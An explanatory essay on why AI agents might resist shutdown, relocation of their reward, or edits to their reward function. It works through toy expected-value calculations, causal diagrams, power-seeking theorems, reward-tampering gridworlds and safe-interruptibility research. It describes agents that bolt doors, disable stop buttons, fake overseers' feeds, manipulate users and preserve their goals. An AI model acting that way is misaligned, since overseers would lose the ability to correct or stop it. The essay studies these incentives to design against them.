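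The threat of losing a reward deters an agent only if the agent would otherwise keep it. Suppose that after a failed attempt the caretaker keeps the robot away from the lamp's new corner. Failure under relocation is then worth 0.81 instead of 5.59, and the threshold rises from 76% to 92%. The same threat has no effect on a robot that expects permanent removal, because it would have lost the lamp anyway. The caretaker would need a separate penalty, and one worth 5 points in present value would raise the threshold for resisting removal from 26% to 56%.

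This assumes that the caretaker notices every failure. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, separates failures that provoke a response from those that nobody notices:

net gain = (chance of success × reward saved) − cost of trying − (chance of detection × extra loss if detected)

Suppose the bolt holds half the time and the robot loses 5 points if it is detected. If the caretaker notices every failure, the robot loses about 0.8 points on average by trying to guard the lamp. If the caretaker notices only two failures in five, the robot gains about 0.7 points on average. Better detection can therefore remove the incentive to guard the lamp, even if the door is no easier to open.

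Bostrom's scheme in the same passage combines a small risk of forfeiture with very steep discounting. The AI receives secret number sequences as reward tokens. The first gives it 99% of all the utility it could ever have, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on, for a discount factor of 0.01 per token. If rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating carries less than 1%, the AI should cooperate, because all the later tokens together are worth too little to justify the extra risk. Byrnes points out that we don't know how to give an AI a chosen utility function, so some details of the scheme no longer work.

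### What a causal diagram can rule out

Before doing any arithmetic, we can check whether resistance could benefit the agent at all. Everitt and colleagues do this with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for the agent's decision, a circle for something in the world, and a diamond for what the agent pursues. An arrow means that one thing may affect another. The agent can have an instrumental incentive to control something, call it X, only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through X to the diamond. For the lamp robot, one such path is:

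robot's action → door → caretaker's entry → lamp in the corner → points

The diagram therefore allows an incentive to control the door, the caretaker's entry or the lamp. It rules out an incentive to control when the caretaker's shift starts, because the robot can't change that, even though it affects the lamp. It also rules out an incentive to scratch the floor, because the robot can do so but scratches don't affect its points. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that an agent can gain by controlling X only if a path runs from its decision through X to its utility, since otherwise either the decision doesn't affect X or X doesn't affect the utility.

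The contents of the diamond depend on what the agent wants. If the robot wants the corner, no arrow leads from the lamp to the diamond, and we can rule out guarding the lamp for that purpose without knowing any probabilities. We can also rule it out if the episode ends before the caretaker arrives, since the diamond then contains only points that the robot will earn anyway. With a discount factor of 0.5, however, every arrow is still there, so the diagram doesn't rule out the incentive, and we need the calculation to see that bolting the door is not worthwhile.

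An arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. If the caretaker has a key that opens the bolt, the diagram may look the same even though the bolt makes no difference. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to show that an incentive is absent.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that a path guarantees an incentive in at least one model with those arrows. The proof constructs a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The agent's utility then equals its decision, so it chooses 1. If we force X to the value it would have had after a decision of 0, the utility falls to 0, so the agent benefits from its control over X. In our example, this would be a room where a bolted door always stops the caretaker and nothing else can happen to the lamp. We still have to find out whether the real room is like that.

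An agent's incentive may not be its reason for acting. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would benefit from controlling something, from an intention, which concerns why the agent chose its policy. A robot that never learned what bolts do has the incentive but can't act on it.

The test also doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from deception. A robot could persuade the caretaker to leave the lamp by behaving well, or by faking the caretaker's video feed. Both methods work through what the caretaker sees, so both satisfy the path criterion. Clark suggests holding the feed truthful and checking whether the robot's best plan becomes less valuable. If it does, the robot stood to gain from deception. This refinement is useful, but someone still has to establish that the robot could fake the feed and would gain by doing so.

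### From some protection to unlimited protection

In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter (2022) describe an agent that is rewarded when a camera sees a 1. The agent can always use more energy to make it less likely that asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling people will stop the camera from seeing that number. They conclude that people would have to compete with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth, and would be left with none.

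Even if the agent could win that contest, as Cohen and Hutter assume, it should seek extra protection only if doing so would gain it more reward than it gives up. Suppose the lamp robot faces a 1% risk at every step of losing the lamp for good. Its expected future reward is then 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 9.17 points instead of 10. Perfect safety would add only 0.83 points, less than the 1 point the robot earns from a step beside the lamp, so it should not miss even one step to get it.

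With a discount factor of 0.99, the same risk cuts the value of the future from 100 points to about 50. The robot should now be willing to miss up to 68 steps of reward to eliminate the risk, provided the lamp is safe in the meantime. But once the risk is down to 0.01% per step, eliminating it is again worth less than a single missed reward, so even a patient agent eventually stops giving up reward for more protection.

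Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this limit because it can protect its reward without giving any up. Its camera can keep recording a 1 while machines build the fortress, and it has no other use for the energy, so any reduction in risk, however small, is worth having. An argument for some protection therefore extends to unlimited protection if the agent has a single goal, has resources it doesn't need for anything else, and can always reduce the risk further. Otherwise, the argument supports only as much protection as the agent finds worth what it must give up.

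Attacking people may not reduce the agent's risk of losing its source of reward. Suppose that people left in peace would have a 5% chance of taking the source, and that an attack on them would have a 10% chance of failing, in which case the agent would lose the source. Attacking would then be a mistake, even if success made the source perfectly safe. The agent might do better to hide the source or move it somewhere remote. However, people who have built one such agent could build a rival, and an agent much stronger than its opponents would risk little in a fight. If the attack in this example had only a 1% chance of failing, attacking would be safer than leaving people in peace.

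Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, observes that classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and by many routes. Once we drop it, the AI faces real trade-offs. A related essay, *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, lists what enters into them besides the chance of success:

- how much the AI wants the power it would gain;
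- how much it dislikes the means;
- how much it dislikes what happens if it fails;
- how satisfied it would be with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue.

A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expects such AIs to place almost no value on not resisting, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. The lamp example suggests that this value depends on the kind of interference. If the lamp is removed, the robot can expect no more reward from it, but if the lamp is only moved, the robot still has nearly everything it wanted.

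Thorstad's point that competing goals can outweigh an incentive also applies here. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes three claims: that something would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. This limits how far we can extend Cohen and Hutter's conclusion beyond agents that care only about their reward, though it does not refute their conclusion about such agents.

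Clark tries to derive a more general incentive. Clark's central claim is that, for an agent with a settled goal, a greater chance of human override lowers the expected success of almost any goal that doesn't itself require human welfare. Clark calls this "nearly analytic", which is fair, because the claim assumes that override only does harm from the agent's point of view and holds everything else fixed. The conclusion then follows almost from the definitions. The claim adds little to Omohundro's argument about the chess robot.

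Whether resistance is worthwhile depends partly on whether the agent needs people. If the caretaker pays for the electricity and changes the bulb, driving them away could be worse for the robot than occasionally losing the lamp, even if driving them away took no effort and was certain to work. This reason not to resist weakens as agents learn to supply themselves. An agent may also see value in correction. A robot that believes the caretaker removes only lamps that are about to start a fire has a reason to let the caretaker in.

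Clark also compares open attack with quieter responses, such as becoming indispensable or influencing the people in charge. Employees and firms almost never try to eliminate their overseers, but they do lobby them and make themselves hard to replace. A check only for open resistance could therefore miss the option that benefits the agent most.

The paper's numerical result, about an agent that cares about a whole population's welfare and could manipulate its few overseers, is less secure. Clark concludes that the harm to the overseers would deter the agent only if they made up at least as large a share of the population as the share of its goal that the agent would gain by manipulating them. This assumes that welfare adds up person by person and that the most the agent could achieve equals the population's entire welfare, which Clark acknowledges is a stipulation. The paper does not estimate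 the gain, so the formula cannot be used to determine whether a real agent would find manipulation worthwhile.

### Theorems about keeping options open

All these calculations require us to know what the agent wants. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what we can predict without knowing it. They consider agents that follow the best possible policy for their reward function, and they define the power of a state s as

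power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest value the agent could achieve starting from state s, R(s) is the reward in s itself, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to do well under many different goals.

A small case illustrates the idea behind the theorems. A robot must enter either a closet, which has one place to stand, or a hall, which has three. It then picks a place and stays there forever. We assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four places in every possible order. In 18 of the 24 orders, the best place is in the hall, so most of these reward functions favour the hall.

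The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the futures available after the first action include a relabelled copy of those available after the second, the first is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second, whatever the discount factor. Designers often model shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, like the closet, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

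If bolting the door leaves the robot with more possible futures than staying put, the theorem may imply that bolting it is better under most rearrangements of the rewards. But our robot has one particular set of rewards, and with a discount factor of 0.5 it should stay beside the lamp. Once we know an agent's rewards, the number of other reward functions that would favour bolting the door doesn't affect the calculation.

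Thorstad argues that the count is a poor guide even when we don't know. We could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. That would mean we could make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, we are no longer predicting its behaviour by counting states.

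He also questions whether an agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged rewards. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most ways of shuffling the values of those outcomes favour a crime, but the helper isn't law-abiding by luck, because upbringing doesn't set those values at random. Training doesn't set an agent's values at random either.

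The main difficulty in applying the theorems to trained policies is that training need not produce an optimal policy, and it tends to produce goals connected with whatever came with reward. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats optimal policies as a formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents and extends the theory to learned policies in a later chapter. Clark describes a further extension by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), who argue that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it has learned some goal that fits its training. Their argument replaces the assumption of an optimal policy with an assumption about which of the fitting goals training selects. Many strange goals would fit the lamp robot's record, but most are far less likely than the few we have already considered.

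Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version of the idea. He uses decision trees and replaces accumulated reward with arbitrary preferences over final outcomes. He concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, if one door leads to lamps and another to chargers, neither choice gives more power for every goal. The idea is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since it could then get whatever outcome it prefers, but a robot that can bolt one door is far from that position.

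## When people change what the agent is rewarded for

The caretaker could also leave the lamp where it is and edit the program so that the robot's lamp gives no reward and a blue lamp across the room does instead. Whether the robot has a reason to stop this depends on whether it judges its future by the current reward rule or by the one that will apply after the edit.

### One edit and three robots

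Suppose the numbers are the same as when the robot could bolt the door, with a discount factor of 0.9. The blue lamp is four steps away. The robot predicts that the caretaker will edit the program after three more steps, and if it locks the computer, it misses its first two points.

If the robot adds up the points it will actually receive, the edit is no different from a relocation, and locking the computer is worthwhile only if the lock has more than a 76% chance of holding. If the blue lamp will give 2 points per step, the robot should set off for it at once, because doing so is worth 0.9⁴ × 20 = 13.1, while even a perfect lock is worth only 8.1.

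Another robot might judge its whole future by the present rule. It foresees that after the edit it will stand beside the blue lamp, which earns no reward under the present rule. For this robot the edit is as bad as removal, so the lock is worthwhile if it has more than a 26% chance of holding, no matter how much reward the blue lamp will bring after the edit.

A third robot also uses the present rule, but it plans as if that rule would always guide its actions. It expects to stand beside its own lamp forever, which is worth 10 points with or without the edit. Locking the computer would reduce this to 8.1, so the robot never locks it. When the edit comes, it reads the new rule and walks to the blue lamp.

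### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues work through these differences in a small grid, where an agent pushes objects by walking into them. The grid contains one diamond, two rocks, a goal area, a user, and two tiles that hold the settings of the reward function. At each step the agent observes this reward:

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each Θ is either +1 or −1, and they change as follows:

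- At the start they are wrong. Rocks count +1 and diamonds −1, although the user wants diamonds.
- If the agent steps on the tile for a setting, that setting flips.
- If the agent steps on the user's tile, both settings take the values the user intended, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

The user is in the agent's way at the start, but the agent can walk around.

A standard agent maximises the reward it will observe, whatever rule produces it. It changes the settings so that the rocks and the diamond each give a reward of +1, then collects them.

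An agent that uses its current reward function and predicts its later choices walks around the user, leaves the settings alone and gathers rocks. If it met the user, it would start collecting diamonds and clearing away rocks, which is bad according to its current reward function.

An agent that uses its current reward function and ignores any later changes to it will plan as if it would go on gathering rocks after meeting the user, so a detour to avoid the user would gain it nothing. When it walks past, the user changes its settings, and from then on it gathers diamonds. However, it has no reason to seek the user out, so a user standing in a far corner might never get to correct it.

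The last agent tries to maximise the reward the user intended. It doesn't know what that reward is, so it treats the user's correction as evidence of what the user intended and doesn't treat any setting as its goal. If it knows the correction is trustworthy, it goes to the user at once and then gathers diamonds.

If the goal area has room for everything, the agents end up with these rewards per step:

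| Agent | In the goal area | Reward under the rule in force | Reward the user intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, foresees later choices | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores later changes | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Treats the user as evidence | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that protects its reward function does worst by the user's standard, because the function it protects is mistaken. If the settings had been right from the start, the same caution would have protected them from accidents. Everitt and colleagues therefore think the choice between the two current-function designs depends on whether guarding against accidents matters more than letting the user make changes.

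Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, report an experiment with a variant of this grid. Words in the grid spell out the reward rule, and the agent can push them around. The rule correctly rewards diamonds at first, but there are more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word so that rocks counted. It collected more reward than an agent using its current function, but did much worse at collecting diamonds. The current-function agent in this experiment was model-free. It learned separate value functions for rocks and diamonds, and followed whichever one matched the rule in the grid. So an agent doesn't have to be a planner to work this way, but it does have to be able to read its reward function. The experiment tested only whether the agent would change the rule, not whether it would obstruct a user trying to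 change it.

### Three assumptions

Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to study agents that judge future outcomes by their current reward function. They show that if such an agent foresees its later choices, the only instrumental goal it can have for that function is to preserve it. An agent that ignores later changes to the function has no instrumental goal for it. These results rest on assumptions that could fail in practice.

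- **The reward function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This fails if others can read it, because the agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- **The reward function is state-based.** It pays for the state of the world and not for its own settings. Suppose the caretaker adds a bonus point for every step on which the program still lists the old lamp. Even a robot that ignores later changes of rule then has a reason to guard the program.
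- **The reward function is uninformative.** Its settings give the agent no information about what will happen in the world. This fails if the user's reaction to a change is revealing. For example, a robot might scramble the program to find out which door the caretaker uses.

An agent that ignores later changes doesn't need the last assumption if it plans as though it will never see the later settings.

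### Learning what people want

The agent that treats the user as evidence seems the best of the four because it wants to be corrected, but an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may be able to influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) argues that such an agent must start with some motives, because otherwise it would have no reason to do anything, including learn. Those motives will affect how it learns new ones.

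*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child adopts whatever answer it gets, then earns 10 points for a career as a banker or 1 for a career as a doctor. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what it expects its parents to answer.

| What the child expects | What it can do by choosing whom to ask | Armstrong and colleagues' term |
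|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, but it doesn't know which | Only find out the answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Choose its own career | Riggable |

In formal terms, a learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions R once the agent has a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same under every policy. It is uninfluenceable if we can write

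P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's history then counts only as evidence about which environment it is in, and the environment determines the reward function. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its reward function is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions while leaving the sides as they are. The chance of ending up with either reward function is still one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it is easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win.

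Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents by Q-learning in a grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Every step cost 0.1 points. They took the mother's answer to be the correct one, and found three kinds of failure:

- When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the agent walked to the mother and back before taking the money, for 9.5 points. It could have had 9.9 by going straight there, but the banker's reward counted only once it had asked.
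- When both parents would say doctor, the agent asked neither. Without an answer, its reward function was an equal mix of the two, so taking the money brought it 4.9 points by its own count. By the correct reward function it earned −0.1, when 0.9 was available.
- When the answers were independent and equally likely, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 points but would earn 2.45 on average by the mother's standard, compared with 5.0 if it had asked her.

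The agent that asked neither parent comes closest to resisting a correction. It could predict the answer and so avoided it, much as the rock-gathering agent walked around the user.

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose something that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point, whichever career follows. If the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child asks the mother, because banker then earns 10 − 1 = 9 points and doctor earns only 1. Yet under either career's reward function, the child would have scored one point more by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce this kind of behaviour if its reward functions are relabelled.

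Their remedy is to have the agent learn what it would have learned under some fixed, harmless policy. They give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. That agent can write the reward itself. If we instead tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written had we never turned it on, writing in the envelope gains it nothing.

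This makes the agent harder to manipulate but also less responsive. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy. An agent that treats corrections as evidence may ignore one that it judges, perhaps wrongly, to be uninformative. It may also interrogate the user by force to get information. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination in which the agent learns from evidence but ignores the possibility that people will change how it learns. The user could then switch the learning off without giving the agent a reason to object.

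### Does a rational agent protect its goals?

Omohundro's chess robot, which would resist an edit that made it play checkers too, is a case of a more general argument:

1. The agent ranks possible futures by the goal it has now.
2. It predicts that its later actions will serve whatever goal it has by then.
3. A later self with a different goal would do less for the present one.
4. The agent therefore ranks futures in which its goal changes below those in which the goal stays the same, and it has a reason to prevent the change.

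Omohundro concludes that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification, but allows that some exceptional systems will want to change theirs.

An agent that cares only about the amount of reward it receives is an exception because it doesn't meet the condition in step 1. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. If the agent scores each future step by the function it will have at that step, no plan can beat submitting the command, which guarantees the maximum discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). The agent would then stop caring about chess. It may still resist a later change that restores the old function, even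 though it welcomed the first change.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* notes this exception in a footnote. It sets aside agents whose only goal is to maximise expected reward, because they may hijack their own reward function, and instead considers agents that value states of the world.

Step 2 of the argument doesn't apply to the robot that expects to follow its present rule forever. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind is indifferent to modifying itself. That makes it easy to correct, but it might also damage itself by accident, because it doesn't foresee how the damage would change its later behaviour.

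If an agent meets both conditions, the argument holds. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that such an agent has an optimal policy that leaves its utility function alone. Everitt, Filan and colleagues strengthen this by showing that under every optimal policy, the agent changes itself only in ways that leave its later actions just as good by its original goal. They call the result close to a tautology, since the agent maximises its original utility by definition. Their theorem covers only changes the agent makes to itself, but they infer that the agent will also resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal. If its designers built it to keep learning what to value, it will also want to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning.

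Step 3 has exceptions too. A change of goal may not affect anything the agent can do, or it may serve the present goal better than keeping that goal would. For example, an agent that wants paperclips might expect people to switch it off once they discover this. If it truly came to want something harmless, it would stay on and might still make some paperclips. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a test for whether an agent has an incentive to change its own goal. We take the value that the present goal assigns to the future in which the goal changes, and cap it at the value of the future in which the goal stays the same. If the cap alters which actions are best, the agent had this incentive. Removing it does not remove the incentive to preserve the goal, so designers have to check for both.

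In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow considers an agent with randomly chosen desires and finds that instrumental rationality produces a bias towards keeping them. We can infer little about one particular robot from a bias over randomly chosen desires, for the same reason that we could infer little from the theorems about power.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the argument for goal preservation even for agents that think ahead. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The usual argument relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal never breaks this requirement, because it can take the means to the goal while it has the goal and no longer needs to after abandoning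 it.

In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic imagines Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She knows the wall won't get painted if she doesn't press it. The critic argues that if she decides not to press the button, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is refusing a necessary means to it.

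Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself of the means to one's goal, but they make an exception when the means is having the goal itself. Marian will fail to paint the wall only after she has stopped wanting to, so she never fails at a goal she has at the time. The critic answers that an agent is means-irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, even if it never actually fails at a goal it still has. This seems right to us if having a goal includes wanting it achieved later, whether or not one still has it then. Another participant, Seth Herd, suspects that the dispute is really about what having a goal includes, since a goal that the agent doesn't care about achieving is hardly a goal in the ordinary sense.

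The dispute is easier to follow in terms of what an agent adds up. Let V₀ be the agent's goal now, Vₜ its goal at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. The agent might maximise either of these totals:

- V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …, which judges every future state by the present goal
- V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …, which judges each state by the goal the agent will have then

A commenter named Petr gives the example of two actions that each make 10 paperclips, one of which also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that looks only at the next step is indifferent between them, but one that counts paperclips over its whole life chooses the action that leaves its goal unchanged. Another commenter observes that an agent that instead adds up its success at whatever goal it has at the time would want to give itself very easy goals.

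Southan replies that the paper argues only that instrumental rationality doesn't prohibit giving up a goal. According to the paper, keeping a goal still usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it. The paper doesn't predict that an AI will abandon its goals, which it might protect for other reasons. Southan finds it plausible that people will build AIs that judge the future by their present goals.

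This doesn't change the earlier calculations for a particular agent. If the agent adds up the first total and foresees its own later choices, it will rank a change of goal low, whether or not philosophers would call it irrational for doing otherwise. But we have to find out whether the agent works this way, because we can't infer it from the fact that the agent is rational or highly capable.

### Accepting one change and resisting another

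How an agent responds to a change in its reward function is a poor guide to how it will respond to losing its lamp. The robot that ignores later changes to its rule never locks the computer, but it does foresee the removal of the lamp, because that is a change to the room. It should therefore bolt the door whenever the bolt has more than a 26% chance of holding. A robot that adds up the points it will receive behaves in much the same way if the new rule gives more points. It lets the caretaker edit the program but still resists losing the lamp while the old rule is in force.

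A robot can also give up a lamp but resist a change to its reward rule. Suppose the present rule rewards standing beside any lamp, and a second lamp is two steps away. Guarding the first lamp is then never worthwhile, so the robot lets the caretaker take it. But suppose the caretaker plans to edit the rule to reward sweeping the floor instead. If the robot judges its future by the present rule and foresees its later choices, it stands to lose everything it values, and it should lock the computer at the same 26%.

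All these robots read their reward function when they plan, but most trained networks do not. If training has given the robot a desire for the lamp, editing the program doesn't change what it wants until someone trains it again. If it doesn't know that more training is coming, or doesn't understand what training would do to it, it has no reason to object to the edit, though it may still bolt the door to keep the lamp. If it does understand, it has a reason to resist the training that follows the edit, just like the robot that judges the future by its present rule. The caretaker may then edit the program without resistance and discover that the robot resists only when training begins.

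## What training teaches an agent about interference

An agent that learns only by trial and error will learn to block interference only if someone interferes during training and the learning rule gives credit to the action that stops the interference. Most of the basic experiments on this question date from 2016 to 2021 and use very small environments, usually with a button that interrupts the agent.

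### A button the agent can disable

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, built a grid in which an agent earns 10 points for every step it spends in a blue cell and loses 1 point for every step elsewhere. A simulated operator walks round the grid, moving once every five steps. When the operator reaches a red cell, it presses a button there and remotely drives the agent away from the blue cell in a random direction. The agent regains control when the operator leaves the red cell. The agent can also walk to the red cell and disable the button for the rest of the trial. It learns by Q-learning over 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

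| When the operator uses the button | What the trained agent does | Points per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Walks to the blue cell and stays there | 9,967 |
| Only after training | Walks back to the blue cell after each press | 5,655 |
| During training | Disables the button, then goes to the blue cell | 9,945 |

An agent would earn 10,000 points by spending all 1,000 steps in the blue cell, and would lose 11 of them for each step spent elsewhere. The agent in the first row spends three steps reaching the blue cell. The agent in the second row spends 395 steps outside it, which is nearly eight extra steps for each of the operator's 50 presses. The agent in the third row spends five steps outside it. Disabling the button therefore takes two extra steps, which loses the agent 22 points but saves it about 4,300. Trying to disable the button would be worthwhile even if it worked only one time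 in 190.

The agent in the second row had just as much to gain from disabling the button, but it never did. In training, disabling the button had lost the agent a few points and gained it nothing, so it had learned to give that action a low score. The large incentive produced no resistance because the agent had not experienced the loss of its source of reward while it was learning.

The third agent found its solution by occasionally moving at random, and Riedl and Harrison expect the search to take much longer if the button is farther away. They doubt that hiding the button would help in a richer world. An agent could discover that it gets more reward after locking a door or disabling the operator, without knowing the button exists.

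### Keeping the loss out of the agent's experience

Riedl and Harrison propose keeping the agent from noticing the interruption. When the operator presses the modified button, the agent's sensor readings start coming from a simulation, and its commands go to a simulated body. In the simulation, the agent is still in the blue cell earning points. Meanwhile, the operator moves the real robot wherever it needs to go.

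Returning the agent from the simulation is harder, because the real robot may now be far from the blue cell. If the agent regained control there, it would experience the walk back and the lost points. After the operator releases the button, Riedl and Harrison run two copies of the agent. One copy, with its learning switched off, steers the real robot back, while the other stays in the simulation and keeps learning. Once the real robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever encountered, the simulated copy's scores replace the real copy's, and learning resumes.

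With this button, the agent counted 9,967 points, the maximum, although the real robot spent 263 steps away from the blue cell or returning to it. The agent never learned to disable the button. Without the second copy, it counted 9,758 points and still left the button alone in the original grid. But when Riedl and Harrison moved the button one cell and set the reward outside the blue cell to 0, an agent without the second copy disabled the button every time, while the full version did not disable it.

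The paper gives no proof that this method works in general, and it lists several ways the method could fail. If tasks are harder in the simulation than in reality, the agent may learn to avoid the button, and if they are easier, it may learn to seek the button. The agent must also already know the way back to its reward and be unable to inspect or change the circuits that switch it to the simulation. The method suits a short interruption much better than the removal of a lamp, because a robot whose lamp is gone for good would have to stay in the simulation permanently.

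### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong looked for a solution in the learning rule itself. They imagine a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The person has nothing against outdoor work, but the interruptions reduce the reward the robot gets from it, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors.

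Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn the task without learning about the interruptions. They describe an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. If the agent's policy is π and the policy it must follow when interrupted is π_INT, it acts according to

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

Here I(s) is the probability that the designers' rule calls for an interruption in state s, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. θ starts below 1 and rises slowly towards it, because an agent that was always interrupted in some state could never learn what its own choices there lead to. The agent is safely interruptible if its own policy π ends up as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

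A safely interruptible agent can earn less reward because it ignores interruptions when choosing what to do. In one example, the discount factor is 0.5 and the agent can earn 0.9 points per step by staying where it is, for a discounted total of 1.8. It could instead earn 1 point per step, for a total of 2, but only by passing through a state where people can interrupt it. If they do so at least half the time, this second option is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account will therefore stay where it is, while a safely interruptible agent will still pursue the 1 point per step, however often people interrupt it.

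Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the world has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The chance that an interruption takes effect must therefore rise slowly enough to allow this exploration. Sarsa, a closely related method, is not safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so.

Orseau and Armstrong also consider an idealised planner that can handle any deterministic world a computer could simulate. With suitable exploration, its average shortfall from the best uninterrupted policy tends to zero over time, so even extreme planning ability does not by itself lead an agent to resist interruption. But no computer could run this planner, and the result depends on treating interruptions as part of the agent's behaviour. They leave open whether methods that search directly for good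 policies can be made safe in the same way. Interruptions the agent knows about in advance, such as one at 2 a.m. every night, might need a different solution.

### How an override enters the update

One interruption of the lamp robot shows why the learning rule matters. The discount factor is 0.9 and α, the size of each correction, is 0.5. The robot is beside the lamp, and its scores are right for a world without interference. Staying is worth 10. Stepping one square to the left is worth 9, because the robot misses one point and can then step straight back. The robot chooses to stay, but the caretaker steers it left.

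A program that uses Q-learning could record this in two ways:

- **The robot stepped left.** The new estimate for stepping left is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The score is already 9, so nothing changes.
- **The robot tried to stay and ended up on the left.** The new estimate is again 9, but now it corrects the score for staying, which falls from 10 to 9.5.

Suppose the caretaker does this on half the steps that the robot begins beside the lamp. Under the second method, the score for staying settles at about 6.6. Spending two steps bolting the door first, which keeps the caretaker out, scores 8.1, so the robot will learn to bolt the door if it tries that often enough. Under the first method, staying keeps its score of 10, and bolting the door scores about two points less.

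Sarsa differs from Q-learning in one term:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning uses the best score available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the score of a′, the action the agent carries out there. Suppose the robot steps onto the square beside the lamp and the caretaker at once steers it left again. Q-learning values the first step at 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, but Sarsa values it at 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. Sarsa therefore lowers the scores of moves that lead to places where people override the robot, even if the program records every move as the robot carried it out. In the safe variant, a′ is drawn from the robot's own policy, whether or not the caretaker let the robot take that action.

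*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) turns this into a general theory. An ordinary Markov decision process includes a function that gives the probability of the next state after an action. The paper's modified-action version adds a second function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that an agent with policy π carries out action a in state s. P_A can represent interference from a person with a stop button, a safety filter, a broken motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent proceed. How an agent responds to this interference depends on whether P_A affects what its learning rule optimises.

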